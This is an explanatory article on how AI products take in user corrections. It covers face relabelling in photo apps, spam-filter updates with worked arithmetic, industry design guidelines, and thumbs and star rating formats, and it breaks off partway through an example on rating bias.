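# User correction in AI products: relabelling, rating and reranking system outputs

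## What user correction is and how it enters an AI product

User correction is any action by which a user fixes, rates, reorders or objects to the output of a deployed AI system. Examples include renaming a face in a photo library, giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, marking a recommended video "not interested", and rewriting a sentence in an email that a language model drafted. Product makers say they invite corrections because they supply data for improving the system and because people are more likely to trust a system they can control.

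### From a wrong name to a changed system

Apple's Photos app is a simple example. According to Apple, a neural network finds the faces and upper bodies in each picture, and other networks turn each face and upper body into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for other pictures of the same person. A clustering algorithm, which typically runs overnight while the device charges, groups embeddings that are close together. Photos uses these groups to build a gallery of people who appear often in the library, and it matches new pictures against that gallery. The user supplies or confirms the names.

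Suppose the Photos app outputs a wrong assignment, putting a picture of a cousin in the group named for the user's sister. According to Apple's *Find People and Pets in Photos on your iPhone or iPad*, the user fixes this by opening the sister's group, selecting the picture and tapping "This is Not [This Person]". The picture then leaves the group. This is the immediate repair, the change a correction makes to the output the user sees.

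For a correction to affect more than one picture, the product has to log it, or store a record of what the user did. Photos then considers "explicit user input", along with the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them, when it decides which clusters make up the gallery. A correction can therefore affect how the app sorts other pictures in the same library. This makes it a lasting change, meaning one that affects later outputs for that user or for everyone. Apple does not state how much weight one rejection has relative to the resemblance between two faces.

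In many products, logged corrections lead to lasting change only after the developer pools them from many users and trains a new version of the model on them. Apple's account of Photos includes no such step. Recognition runs on the user's device, and some of the most effective data for training the underlying network came from paid participants around the world. As far as this account goes, the network could stay the same no matter how many wrong faces users reject.

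Users can easily see that the cousin's picture has gone, but a better grouping next week is much harder to notice because the improvement is the absence of a mistake. One tester of a different photo organiser, quoted in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), found no message confirming that the system would learn from saving or dismissing its suggestions.

### Three destinations

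A correction can apply to the output on the screen, the user's profile (the history, settings and learned preferences that a product keeps for one person) or the model that everyone uses. One tap may apply to all three or only one, and the button rarely shows which.

Some corrections change only the output. For example, a person who dislikes an automatic crop may drag the frame to a better position without affecting anything else. In some cases, Microsoft recommends that after one correction the system offer to fix similar outputs in the same step and show how it identified them. Some controls only appear to change the model. Google's *Feedback + Control* notes that a "show less of this" control may simply filter what the user sees and have no effect on future recommendations.

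Corrections to photo labels mostly concern the user's profile. Google Photos works much like Apple's app. Users can remove or replace a face label, and the app sometimes shows two groups and asks whether they are the same person, offering "Same", "Different" and "Not sure" as answers. The labels stay private to the account. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups* directs people to a separate "Send feedback" button to report poor suggestions. Apple has a similar channel for its generative features, called Report a Concern, and may use submissions to train models.

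By contrast, chatbot companies often use ratings to train the model that all users share. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a person who has opted out of training can still press thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company may then train on the entire conversation around that rating. For the commercial products covered by Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company likewise does not train on customers' conversations by default but may train on a conversation that a user rates. Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. A thumbs-down in these products may help shape a future model, but it does not adapt the current one to the person who pressed it.

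Where a correction goes also determines how soon it takes effect. Apple's *Defining the role of machine learning in your app* distinguishes models that improve as people use them from models that improve only when the app updates. Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner, adapts as the owner's face changes over the years, whereas object recognition in Photos improves with each new release of the operating system.

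### Feedback and the terms of machine learning

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a new label. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as a click, a skipped song or a rephrased question. This inference can easily be wrong. Apple's *Implicit feedback* points out that someone may view a photo, send it in a message and add it to a shared album without being fond of it. Some actions provide both kinds of feedback. A public "like" is a deliberate message to other people, and a recommender system may also treat it as evidence of what the user wants to see.

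Google and Apple define explicit feedback differently. Google counts a report that a photo label is wrong as explicit feedback. Apple reserves the term for answers to a specific request from the app, so Apple's *Corrections* classes a correction as implicit feedback, and Apple's *Explicit feedback* classes marking a favourite the same way. Google's definition is more useful for following corrections through a product. A user who rejects a wrong name has made a deliberate judgement, whether or not the app asked for it, so the developer has to guess less about what the user meant than with a click.

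How developers can use either kind depends on how the system works. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, usually using examples. A label is the category, tag or name given to an example, such as "sister" or "spam", and is treated as the right answer in training. A classifier is a model that picks a label for each input, typically by computing a score for every candidate label and taking the highest. Search engines and recommenders compute a ranking score for each item and sort the items by it.

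Text is different because a request for a letter or a summary has no single right answer. Developers often train text models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a reward signal (a number rating that output), and is shifted by training towards outputs that earn higher rewards. A corrected name can become a label, which gives the right answer, while a thumbs-down can become part of a reward signal, where a low reward indicates only that the output was poor.

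### What the design guidelines ask for

Microsoft, Google and Apple all published guidelines for AI products in May and June 2019, and each set covers correction. Microsoft's set, the shortest, has 18 rules, which Amershi and colleagues distilled from 168 candidate recommendations found in products, articles and research. Under Guideline 9, "Support efficient correction", designers should make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. Under Guideline 15, they should encourage granular feedback, meaning preferences that people can express about particular items during ordinary use. Under Guideline 16, they should convey the consequences of a user's action, either by updating the product at once or by explaining how the action will affect its later behaviour. Guideline 17 covers global controls, the settings that apply everywhere.

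The team tested the guidelines on 49 practitioners in human-computer interaction, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company. Each took one feature of a familiar product, from 20 products in ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants, and looked for places where the feature applied or violated each guideline. After cleaning, 785 examples remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. In one violation, an activity tracker let its owner delete a step count but not edit it. In another, a shopping site kept recommending things that the customer had just bought and gave no way to deselect them. In a third, a voice assistant didn't ask for feedback even when the user cancelled a reminder immediately after setting it.

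The study shows that designers can recognise the guidelines in real products and find them relevant. It did not set out to measure whether products that follow the guidelines collect better data or earn more trust. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports later experiments in which 1,042 participants compared productivity software that applied a guideline with software that violated it. Participants preferred the software that applied the guideline in almost all of the experiments, though this does not show that they trusted it more. Researchers have since applied the inspection method to generative AI. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), 24 experts at eBay judged how 12 products collect feedback.

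In an early round of Microsoft's testing, several evaluators on the team itself mistook changing a setting for correcting an output, a difficulty that bears directly on the three destinations. The team added "global" to the guideline on settings, but the 49 practitioners then confused feedback with global controls six more times. If usability specialists lose track of how widely an action applies, ordinary users probably do too.

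Google's chapter devotes much of its advice to this problem and gives five possible replies to a user who has rated a suggestion in a running app. The first, "Thanks for your feedback", promises nothing. The second mentions improving future recommendations for all users, and the third mentions improving this user's own. The fourth says the next run will not include hills, and the fifth says the recommendations have already changed. Each message is honest only if the app uses the feedback as the message implies. The chapter also warns that the model may group content differently from the way users do. For example, a parent who wants more videos about parenthood may find that the system has recorded a preference for one creator's videos.

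Apple advises that an app should show the corrected content instantly, save the change so that nobody has to make it twice, and let people correct their own corrections. Where possible, it should offer guided corrections, such as a list of alternative transcriptions, which take less effort than freeform ones, such as adjusting a crop by hand.

Apple tells developers to act immediately on explicit feedback, while Google says that improvements to a model can almost never be implemented immediately. They can both be right, because an app can hide an unwanted item within a second even if the shared model isn't updated until there is more data or a new release. The companies do disagree about ratings. Microsoft wants designers to encourage feedback, and its *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* cites as a good example an Excel feature that displays "Is this helpful?" with each suggestion.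 Google approves of paired thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because the two answers are unambiguous. Apple advises against asking for both positive and negative feedback, because good suggestions need no response, and prefers options that state their effect, such as "Suggest less pop music". Apple's approach saves users work, but it leaves developers with complaints and no deliberate praise to compare them with.

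None of the three sets of guidelines gives developers much instruction on what to do with a correction once they receive it. This was partly deliberate at Microsoft, where Amershi and colleagues left out advice about the model itself and kept to what an evaluator can see in the interface, which largely excludes logging, pooling and retraining. Google covers data and training more fully. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts 113 guidelines in Google's guidebook and 59 from Apple. Wright and colleagues found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines, and they judged many of the guidelines "aspirational rather than practical". *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) draws on 280 industry guidelines and interviews with 21 practitioners at 14 organisations.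 It observes that such guidelines point towards combining interface design with model building, but that concrete knowledge of how teams can do this is lacking. Teams need that knowledge to handle correction, because designers create the controls for it and engineers decide what the user's input will change.

### Data and trust

The guidelines treat correction as good for both the model and the user. Google calls feedback a way to improve the technology and adds that users with the right level of control are "more likely to trust" the system. It cites no study for this, though its reference list includes work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on whether people will use an algorithm that they can slightly modify. Amershi and colleagues were more cautious and dropped "build trust" from their list because they considered it too vague to design for. They kept specific rules that they thought likely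 to contribute to trust.

The companies acknowledge that both benefits have limits. Apple tells developers to check that a correction will lead to better results before using it to update a model, and warns that relying on corrections to make up for poor output may erode people's trust. Microsoft adds that repeated correction can be more work for users than doing the task themselves, in which case the designer should consider disabling the feature. The two benefits can also affect each other, because a loss of trust can spoil the data. Google suggests that some people who think their feedback benefits only the developer may give bad feedback on purpose.

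In the products described above, fixing an output for the user is separate from improving the model. Rejecting a wrong face in Photos improves one person's library but, according to Apple, does not help train the shared network. Rating an answer in Anthropic's commercial products may improve a later model but does not fix the answer for the person who rated it. Evidence about correction therefore needs to cover two questions: whether users' corrections improve a system's later outputs, and whether being able to correct a system gives users calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. A feature that made people trust an unreliable system more would not give them calibrated trust, however much data it collected.

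## Relabelling: fixing a wrong category or tag

Relabelling means replacing a category, tag or name that the system assigned. Developers can learn from it more directly than from most other corrections, because the user either supplies the right answer or rules out a wrong one. A spam filter has only two categories, so when someone clicks "Not spam" on a message from their landlord, the developer gets a complete training example consisting of the message and its label.

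### How one correction changes a spam filter

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows what a single example does. The model holds a weight for each word and a constant called the bias. To score a message, it adds the bias to the weights of the words that appear and converts the total, z, into a probability of spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose "invoice" is the only word in the landlord's message that has a weight. The weight is 1.0 and the bias is 0.4, so z is 1.4 and the probability of spam is 0.80. The filter hides everything above 0.5, so it hides this message.

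Clicking "Not spam" sets the correct answer, y, to 0 (it would be 1 for spam). Training then adjusts each weight according to the error, p − y:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (p − y) × x

Here x is 1 if the word appears in the message and 0 if it does not, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The bias follows the same rule, with x always equal to 1. At a learning rate of 0.5, an error of 0.80 lowers both the weight and the bias by 0.40. The total falls to 0.60 and the probability to 0.65, so the filter still classifies the message as spam. A second correction brings the probability below 0.5.

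| | Weight of "invoice" | Bias | Spam probability with "invoice" | Spam probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After one correction | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| After two corrections | 0.28 | −0.32 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The last column shows that the two clicks about the landlord also affected messages the user had expressed no opinion about. Messages with no known words started at 0.60, which counted as spam, and fell to 0.42 after the clicks.

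A developer could make the filter learn faster. With a learning rate above about 0.87, one click would release the landlord's message. But one mistaken click would then change how the filter classifies every similar message, so a filter that many people share needs more evidence than one click.

A user who finds the landlord's email in the spam folder wants it in the inbox today, so products pair an immediate override, which applies whatever the model's score, with slower learning. In Gmail, reporting a message as spam moves it out of the inbox at once. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, later emails from the same sender may also go to the spam folder, and Gmail gets better at identifying similar emails as the user reports more of them. Google also receives a copy of the reported email. User reports are one of several signals. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*,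 lists user input alongside the sender's IP address, the domain and whether bulk senders are authenticated.

Some overrides are fixed rules. According to the University of Tennessee, Knoxville's help page *Gmail*, Gmail will not mark messages as spam if the sender is in the user's contacts. Gmail also keeps treating a blocked sender's messages as spam, even after the user moves one out of the spam folder. These rules take effect immediately and predictably, but each covers only one sender in one account and does not help the filter classify mail from new senders.

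### Correcting groups of faces

The categories in a photo app are the people in one user's life, so they can't be set in advance. Apple's Photos stores several example faces for each person, so a correction can take effect by changing which faces are stored under which person, without retraining.

Merging two face groups is riskier than keeping them apart. Faces joined in the first pass of Apple's algorithm stay joined, so Apple tuned that pass to accept only very close matches, which leaves many small groups for a second pass to merge. Google also warns Google Photos users that they cannot undo a merge of two face groups, so a parent who accidentally merges twins has to move the pictures back one by one.

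Users sometimes remove a picture from a group even though its label is right. Android Police's *You can now tell Google Photos why a pic doesn't belong* (2019) reported that the app had begun asking users why they were removing a picture. The options included "Wrong person" and "Not a person", for statues and book covers, but also "Not the main subject" and "Blurry or poor quality". The last two apply to pictures that show the right person. If Google treated every removal as a wrong label, a model trained on the removals would learn that a blurred picture of the user's sister shows somebody else.

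### Interactive machine learning and active learning

Before products offered such buttons, users usually had to send their corrections through a specialist. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning practitioners clustered protein structures for biochemists. At each meeting the biochemists raised objections, for example that two proteins belonged in different clusters. The practitioners then adjusted the settings and brought new clusters to the next meeting. This was so slow that the team later developed algorithms that could respond to new objections in a single session.

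That later approach is an example of interactive machine learning. Amershi and colleagues define this as a process in which the model updates immediately after the user's input, and each update makes a small change to one aspect of the model. Users can then see what their correction did and use that to choose the next one. They credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) with introducing the term to research on human-computer interaction, although *Interactive machine learning* (2001), an article about letting users build classifiers, had already used it.

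Fails and Olsen's system, Crayons, learned to separate parts of an image, such as a hand and its background. The user painted a few strokes of each, and the system classified every pixel and displayed the result. In one example, the first classifier labelled much of the hand as background. The user painted more skin there, and the next version labelled some background as skin. A third round largely fixed this. Twenty images contain over a million pixels, but designers typically painted around 100,000 because they painted only what needed correcting, according to the extract from the paper in Knox's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*.

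Crayons users had to decide for themselves which pixels to label. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis from Brigham Young University, tested seven techniques for guiding them, all forms of active learning, in which the model selects the examples to be labelled, often those it is least certain about. A spam filter that worked this way would request a label for a message with a spam probability of 0.52 before one with 0.99, since labelling the second would probably improve the filter very little.

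Active learning can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but its theory assumes that the person is an "oracle" who answers any number of questions correctly. Amershi and colleagues report an experiment by Cakmak and others in which people taught a robot by example. The robot's constant questions annoyed them, and some said that they began to "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. The robot learned just as fast when it asked only some of the time, and people preferred this. They liked it best when they could choose when the robot asked. The "Not sure" button in Google Photos at least lets users avoid guessing.

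### Correcting the reasons as well as the label

A new label doesn't include the reason the old one was wrong. Suppose Alice moves a message from her colleague Bob about hockey into her sports folder. The classifier may learn to put messages about hockey there, or messages from Bob. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce explanatory debugging, in which the system shows the reasons for its prediction and the user corrects those reasons.

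Their prototype, EluciDebug, resembles an email program with two topic folders. It lists the words behind its predictions, and users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. The underlying classifier is naive Bayes, which scores a folder by combining the probabilities of the message's words in that folder. It estimates each probability as:

P(word | folder) = (v + F) / (sum of all v + sum of all F)

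F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The term v is a virtual count, usually 1, which gives a word that never occurs there a probability above zero. The sums cover every word the classifier uses. Dragging a bar upwards increases v, as if the user had added extra occurrences of the word.

Suppose the classifier uses 100 words, which occur 400 times in total in the hockey folder, including 4 occurrences of "Stanley". With v set to 1 for every word, the probability of "Stanley" is 5/500, or 1.0%. If the user raises v for "Stanley" to 6, the probability roughly doubles to 10/505, or 2.0%. If all the real counts then grow tenfold, the probability falls to 46/4,105, or 1.1%, so the user's adjustment has almost no effect. To prevent this, EluciDebug recalculates v as new labels arrive, keeping the adjustment in proportion to the real counts.

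Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages. Everyone started with five labelled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages placed in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of a category's messages that the classifier places in it).

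| Average result | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with a short list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 gain per action, short list | 0.16 points out of 100 | 0.34 points out of 100 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could correct the classifier's reasons improved it about twice as much with each action and understood it better. They did not report a heavier workload. But their advantage in accuracy depended on the labels-only version limiting its classifier to ten words. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on the labelled messages without that limit, the labels-only group's classifiers were more accurate, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages.

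The labels-only group never did better for the same number of actions. Correcting reasons therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce, as when Alice has just created a folder. It can also distract people from labelling. Three participants with the full version labelled no messages. Participants also didn't understand all of the explanations. The group that saw them averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about how the number of messages in each folder affected predictions.

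A person can edit the short list of words in a Naive Bayes model, but most current models have nothing equivalent. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, observe that changing parameters directly is often ineffective or inefficient with complex models, particularly for inexperienced users. One alternative is to keep the editable part separate, as in *HEPHA* (2025), an image-labelling tool for specialised fields. Its users correct labels and edit the rules the tool uses to assign them.

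### Errors that users miss or get wrong

Users can correct only the errors they see. In a photo library, a stranger in the sister's group is easy to spot, but a picture of the sister that the app left out is hidden among thousands of others. Medical software has the same problem. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to flag recurring false alarms on chest X-rays, such as nipple shadows and heart monitor leads, which they could easily recognise. When the software misses a tumour, there is no alert for them to flag.

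False alarms from a spam filter are harder to notice than missed spam, because missed spam appears in the inbox while a real message caught by the filter goes to a folder that many people rarely open. If users report missed spam more often than false alarms, their labels push the filter towards hiding more mail. This is a form of selection bias, which also affects ratings. In the logistic model, every spam report raises the bias term and therefore the score of every message.

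The hidden error, a real message filtered as spam, is usually the more harmful one too, as Amershi and colleagues point out in *Power to the People*. A developer can allow for this by raising the threshold for hiding a message. If losing a real message is nine times as bad as seeing an unwanted one, the filter minimises expected harm by hiding only messages with a spam probability above 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The landlord's message, with a probability of 0.80, would then have reached the inbox without any correction.

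Some corrections are wrong, which researchers call label noise. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson criticise work on interactive learning for often ignoring this, and consider it especially important when the person's mental workload is high. Software can catch some mistakes as people make them. During a month in a commercial labelling operation, *RE-AD* (2026) flagged labels that seemed to break the project's instructions. Annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged labels and dismissed the rest, which the paper counts as false alarms. Since the annotators were judging flags on their own work, some of those dismissals may have been mistakes too.

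Developers can also pool labels from several users and take the majority label. Suppose three people label the same message independently, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

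This gain shrinks if people tend to make the same mistakes. If the three always give the same answer, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one person. If they share a single judgement on half of the messages and judge the other half independently, the majority is right 84.8% of the time. Shared mistakes are likely when a message is designed to deceive. Google warns on its help page about senders who replace the letter O in a familiar address with a zero, and a trick that fools one recipient will probably fool others. If each person has only a 40% chance of judging such a message correctly, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so pooling makes the label less accurate.

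Pooling also works poorly when users' tastes differ. One subscriber may want a shop's newsletter while another considers it spam, and both can be right about their own inbox. In such cases, it makes more sense to change the user's own profile than the shared model. Google advises people to unsubscribe from mailing lists they joined but no longer want, which removes the newsletter without labelling it as spam for anyone else.

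### Professional users

Some of the clearest recent evidence that relabelling improves a working system comes from banking. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a classifier for trade-finance documents with 80 categories, many nearly synonymous. The classifier compares each document with labelled examples and accepts the best category if the match is strong enough. Otherwise it passes the document to a language model and, if that model is also uncertain, to a human reviewer. Reviewers corrected 1,945 of the 30,233 documents in the production stream, or 6.4%. The system's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories equally, rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

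The corrections took effect without retraining, which at a bank can require weeks of review even for a minor update. HIRA adds each corrected document to its examples with a weight of e^(−m/0.1), where m is the correct category's initial score minus the highest initial score of any other category. The weight is about 2.7 if the correct category was behind by 0.1 and about 0.37 if it was ahead by 0.1. A cap of 10 on the weight stops one confident but mistaken correction from dominating later decisions. HIRA also records which categories it confuses and gives the language model words that help distinguish them. *MADP* (2026), an invoice-processing system, also takes in human corrections without retraining its models.

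Corrections account for only part of HIRA's advantage over a language model alone. On a public set of tobacco-industry documents, the language model alone scored 0.77. HIRA scored 0.88 with 100 labelled examples, before any corrections, and 0.94 after 518 corrections. Reviewers cannot correct every error, because HIRA does not send them documents that it classifies confidently but wrongly.

How much professionals have to correct depends on how often the first label is right. *Real-time structuring of the clinical information section for dopamine transporter SPECT reporting* tested software that turns free-text clinical information into structured entries for brain-scan reports. Of 595 cases from outside the development data, 75% needed no correction, and the average was 0.34 corrections per case. But starting from a machine's label does not always save time. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget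 Constraints*, two ophthalmologists marked signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 images. For each image, one doctor had AI assistance and the other did not. The average difference in time was not statistically significant, though 36 images may have been too few to detect a modest saving.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy and graded their severity. Each person reviewed some notes manually and others with labels from a system based on language models. The system's labels cut the median time per note from 428 to 242 seconds and raised the odds that a reviewer's labels completely matched the reference labels by 45%, although the confidence interval ran from 1% to 108%. The system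 had also run on live hospital notes for three months, but staff did not use its output.

With assistance, reviewers agreed much more on the severity of current side effects, but their overall accuracy in grading severity did not change significantly. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, rose from between 0.22 and 0.51 to between 0.82 and 0.85. This is probably because reviewers who saw the same suggestion tended to accept it, even when it was wrong. If so, their errors were no longer independent, and a majority vote among them would correct fewer mistakes than the high agreement would suggest. Training the next model on these labels would also feed it some of the system's own errors as if people had confirmed them.

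## Ratings: thumbs, stars and comments

Users can rate outputs that have no single right answer, such as a chatbot's summary or a film recommendation, often with one tap. But few users do so, and those who do may not be typical.

### What each format records

| Format | What the user decides | What the developer can store | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the output was good or bad | One of two values | How good or bad it was, and why |
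| Star scale | How good it was | Usually one of five values | Why, and whether one person's three stars equal another's |
| Preset reasons | Which of the listed descriptions apply | One or more categories | Anything missing from the list |
| Free text | What to write about it | A comment | How common the problem is, until someone sorts the comments |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two outputs is better | A preference between them | Whether either was any good |

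Google notes that positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, can mean anything from "this is OK" to wanting nothing else from now on, and suggests that developers give such ambiguous feedback less influence on the model.

With thumbs, people may rate answers to hard questions lower than answers to easy ones, whichever model wrote them. A side-by-side choice avoids this problem because both answers respond to the same request. But if both are wrong, the user's choice still records one as better.

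Many products combine formats by following a thumb with preset reasons or a text box. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe how this sequence changed in ChatGPT. In May 2023, pressing a thumb opened a text box with checkboxes about whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Users who regenerated an answer could mark the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a list of preset reasons appeared where the text box had been, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to choose one.

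Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, developer forums and a paid research panel. Of those surveyed, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product or report a fault. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT.

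Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this pattern to the design of the controls. Their survey can't establish that, because everyone used the same interface. People may simply run into faults more often than ethical problems.

### From stars to thumbs at Netflix

Netflix's 2017 change of rating format is a well-known case of a company giving up detail to get more ratings. Netflix had relied on five-star ratings when it began personalising recommendations. According to Variety, it had at one point collected over 10 billion of them, and more than half of its members had rated more than 50 titles.

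In 2016 Netflix tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of users. The thumbs drew three times as many ratings as the stars, an increase of 200% (Samuelson, 2017, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, citing Variety).

Three thumb ratings can carry more or less information than one star rating, depending on how people use them. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A choice among five equally likely star ratings carries about 2.3 bits. A thumb carries at most one bit, so three thumbs carry at most three. But if 90% of thumbs point up, each carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and three carry about 1.4. Star ratings also carry less information when most people choose the same few values.

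Stars and thumbs also collect different opinions. Netflix's vice-president of product, Todd Yellin, said there was a big disconnect between how people rated titles and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). Someone may give a serious documentary five stars out of respect but spend most evenings watching comedies. Netflix explained in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that a thumbs-up means the member likes a title and wants similar suggestions, while a thumbs-down means Netflix should stop suggesting that title. A member can therefore give a thumbs-down to a film without thinking it is bad.

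The test result shows that more people will answer an easier question, but not that their answers improved Netflix's recommendations. Testing that would require comparing what members in each group went on to watch and enjoy. Netflix had also come to find star ratings less relevant than other signals, so ratings of either kind were only part of what it used.

### Finding and understanding the controls

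Thumbs have since become the usual format for generative AI. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study by Alisa Frik and colleagues in Berkeley and at eBay, examined 40 products with generative features as of March 2025. Eight had no feedback mechanism for those features, including one of eBay's own tools. The other 80% did collect feedback, but the share across the whole industry is probably lower, because the researchers picked mostly popular products from large companies.

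Twenty-four eBay experts, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, judged 12 of these products. Each assessed three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the controls were to find and whether users could cancel. The researchers then built a prototype and tested it with 13 eBay users. Each user watched a video of an eBay AI feature, imagined a problem such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and thought aloud while trying to report it.

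All 13 users noticed thumbs placed below an output, and they understood these faster than thumbs above it because they read down the screen. Some missed thumbs laid over a generated image, where the icons blended into the picture. The experts found controls harder to discover inside a menu or when hidden until the user hovered over an answer. The users mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives, and one said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

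Users disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the item they had just received or to the whole feature, even when the feature produced only one item. Features with several outputs caused more confusion. If a shopping assistant writes a paragraph and recommends five listings, a thumbs-down below them could refer to the paragraph, one of the listings or the assistant itself. A developer who assumes it refers to the paragraph will sometimes record a good paragraph as bad.

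Frik and colleagues suggest giving each part of an output its own labelled thumbs. They haven't fully tested this, and their experts worried that it would confuse people in a different way and take more effort. A label such as "Share feedback on image" may help where there is room for it.

**Preset reasons.** Most users liked having a list of common problems to choose from, and some thought it made the company more likely to act, because staff could send each report to the right team. They considered eight options a reasonable number, but most were unsure whether they could select more than one or assumed they couldn't. The experts also found options in existing products that made sense mainly to developers, such as "overactive refusal" and "being lazy".

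**Harm and bias.** Every list of preset reasons covered the quality of the output, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, sometimes on a second screen. A company may therefore receive few reports of bias simply because its form doesn't mention it. Thumbs can also miss serious problems because some users see them as only a vote. When they imagined a harmful output, these users ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it.

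Adding options doesn't fully solve this. Users took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues recommend two broader options, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". These are easier to understand, but a company that uses them can no longer count reports of bias separately from reports of other offensive content. The researchers also recommend a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases.

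In some existing products, users saw only "feedback submitted" or a tick that faded away. The prototype showed a short thank-you message, which users appreciated as confirmation that their feedback had gone through. Several said it gave them the impression that the company would take their feedback seriously, though the prototype was a mock-up and no company had acted on their feedback. The message also had a link for withdrawing the feedback within six seconds, but many users didn't notice it until the researchers pointed it out.

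Thirteen participants are enough to reveal confusing designs, but too few to estimate how many users each design would confuse. All were eBay customers aged 36 to 70, and they reported imaginary problems while a researcher watched. The study did not measure whether the prototype would attract more ratings or more accurate ones. eBay funded the research, employed two of the four authors and edited the paper to remove confidential information, although the two authors from outside the company ran and analysed the user tests.

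### Who rates, and what that does to the data

Most answers from chat assistants receive no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns over nine weeks. They rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, or 2% of the total, so the response rate is more than three times as high when measured by conversation rather than by turn.

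Users report much higher rates. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 53% of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The two figures measure different things, since one session can contain many answers. The survey also recruited people who gave feedback and relied on their memory, so server logs are a better guide to how much rating data a company will receive.

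Users also rarely type praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25% of user messages contained positive feedback, because satisfied people often end the conversation instead. The developer then can't tell a satisfied user from one who gave up.

The people who rate differ from those who don't. Among Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents, daily users of ChatGPT were more likely to use the thumbs, and people who had used other AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. Of 78 respondents who had used none of the three feedback methods, 35% said this was because they didn't know about them. People who tried ChatGPT once and never came back had little chance to appear in its ratings.

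Google lists several reasons people give feedback, including payment, status, helping others and the satisfaction of expressing an opinion. It warns that payment may lower the quality of feedback and that people who want to help others or express themselves may give more extreme opinions. It also suggests that some people won't give feedback if someone else has already made their point.

Rated conversations may also be a skewed sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Claude's answers to study changes over time, cautions that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or notably bad. Ordinary conversations would then be scarce in the data. The researchers used rated conversations partly because Anthropic keeps them longer than unrated ones, so a study of older conversations may have to rely on the small share that users rated.

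To see how large the effect can be, suppose an assistant gives a million answers, 5% of them bad. Users rate 2% of the bad answers, always with a thumbs-down, and 0.5% of the good ones, always with a thumbs-up.

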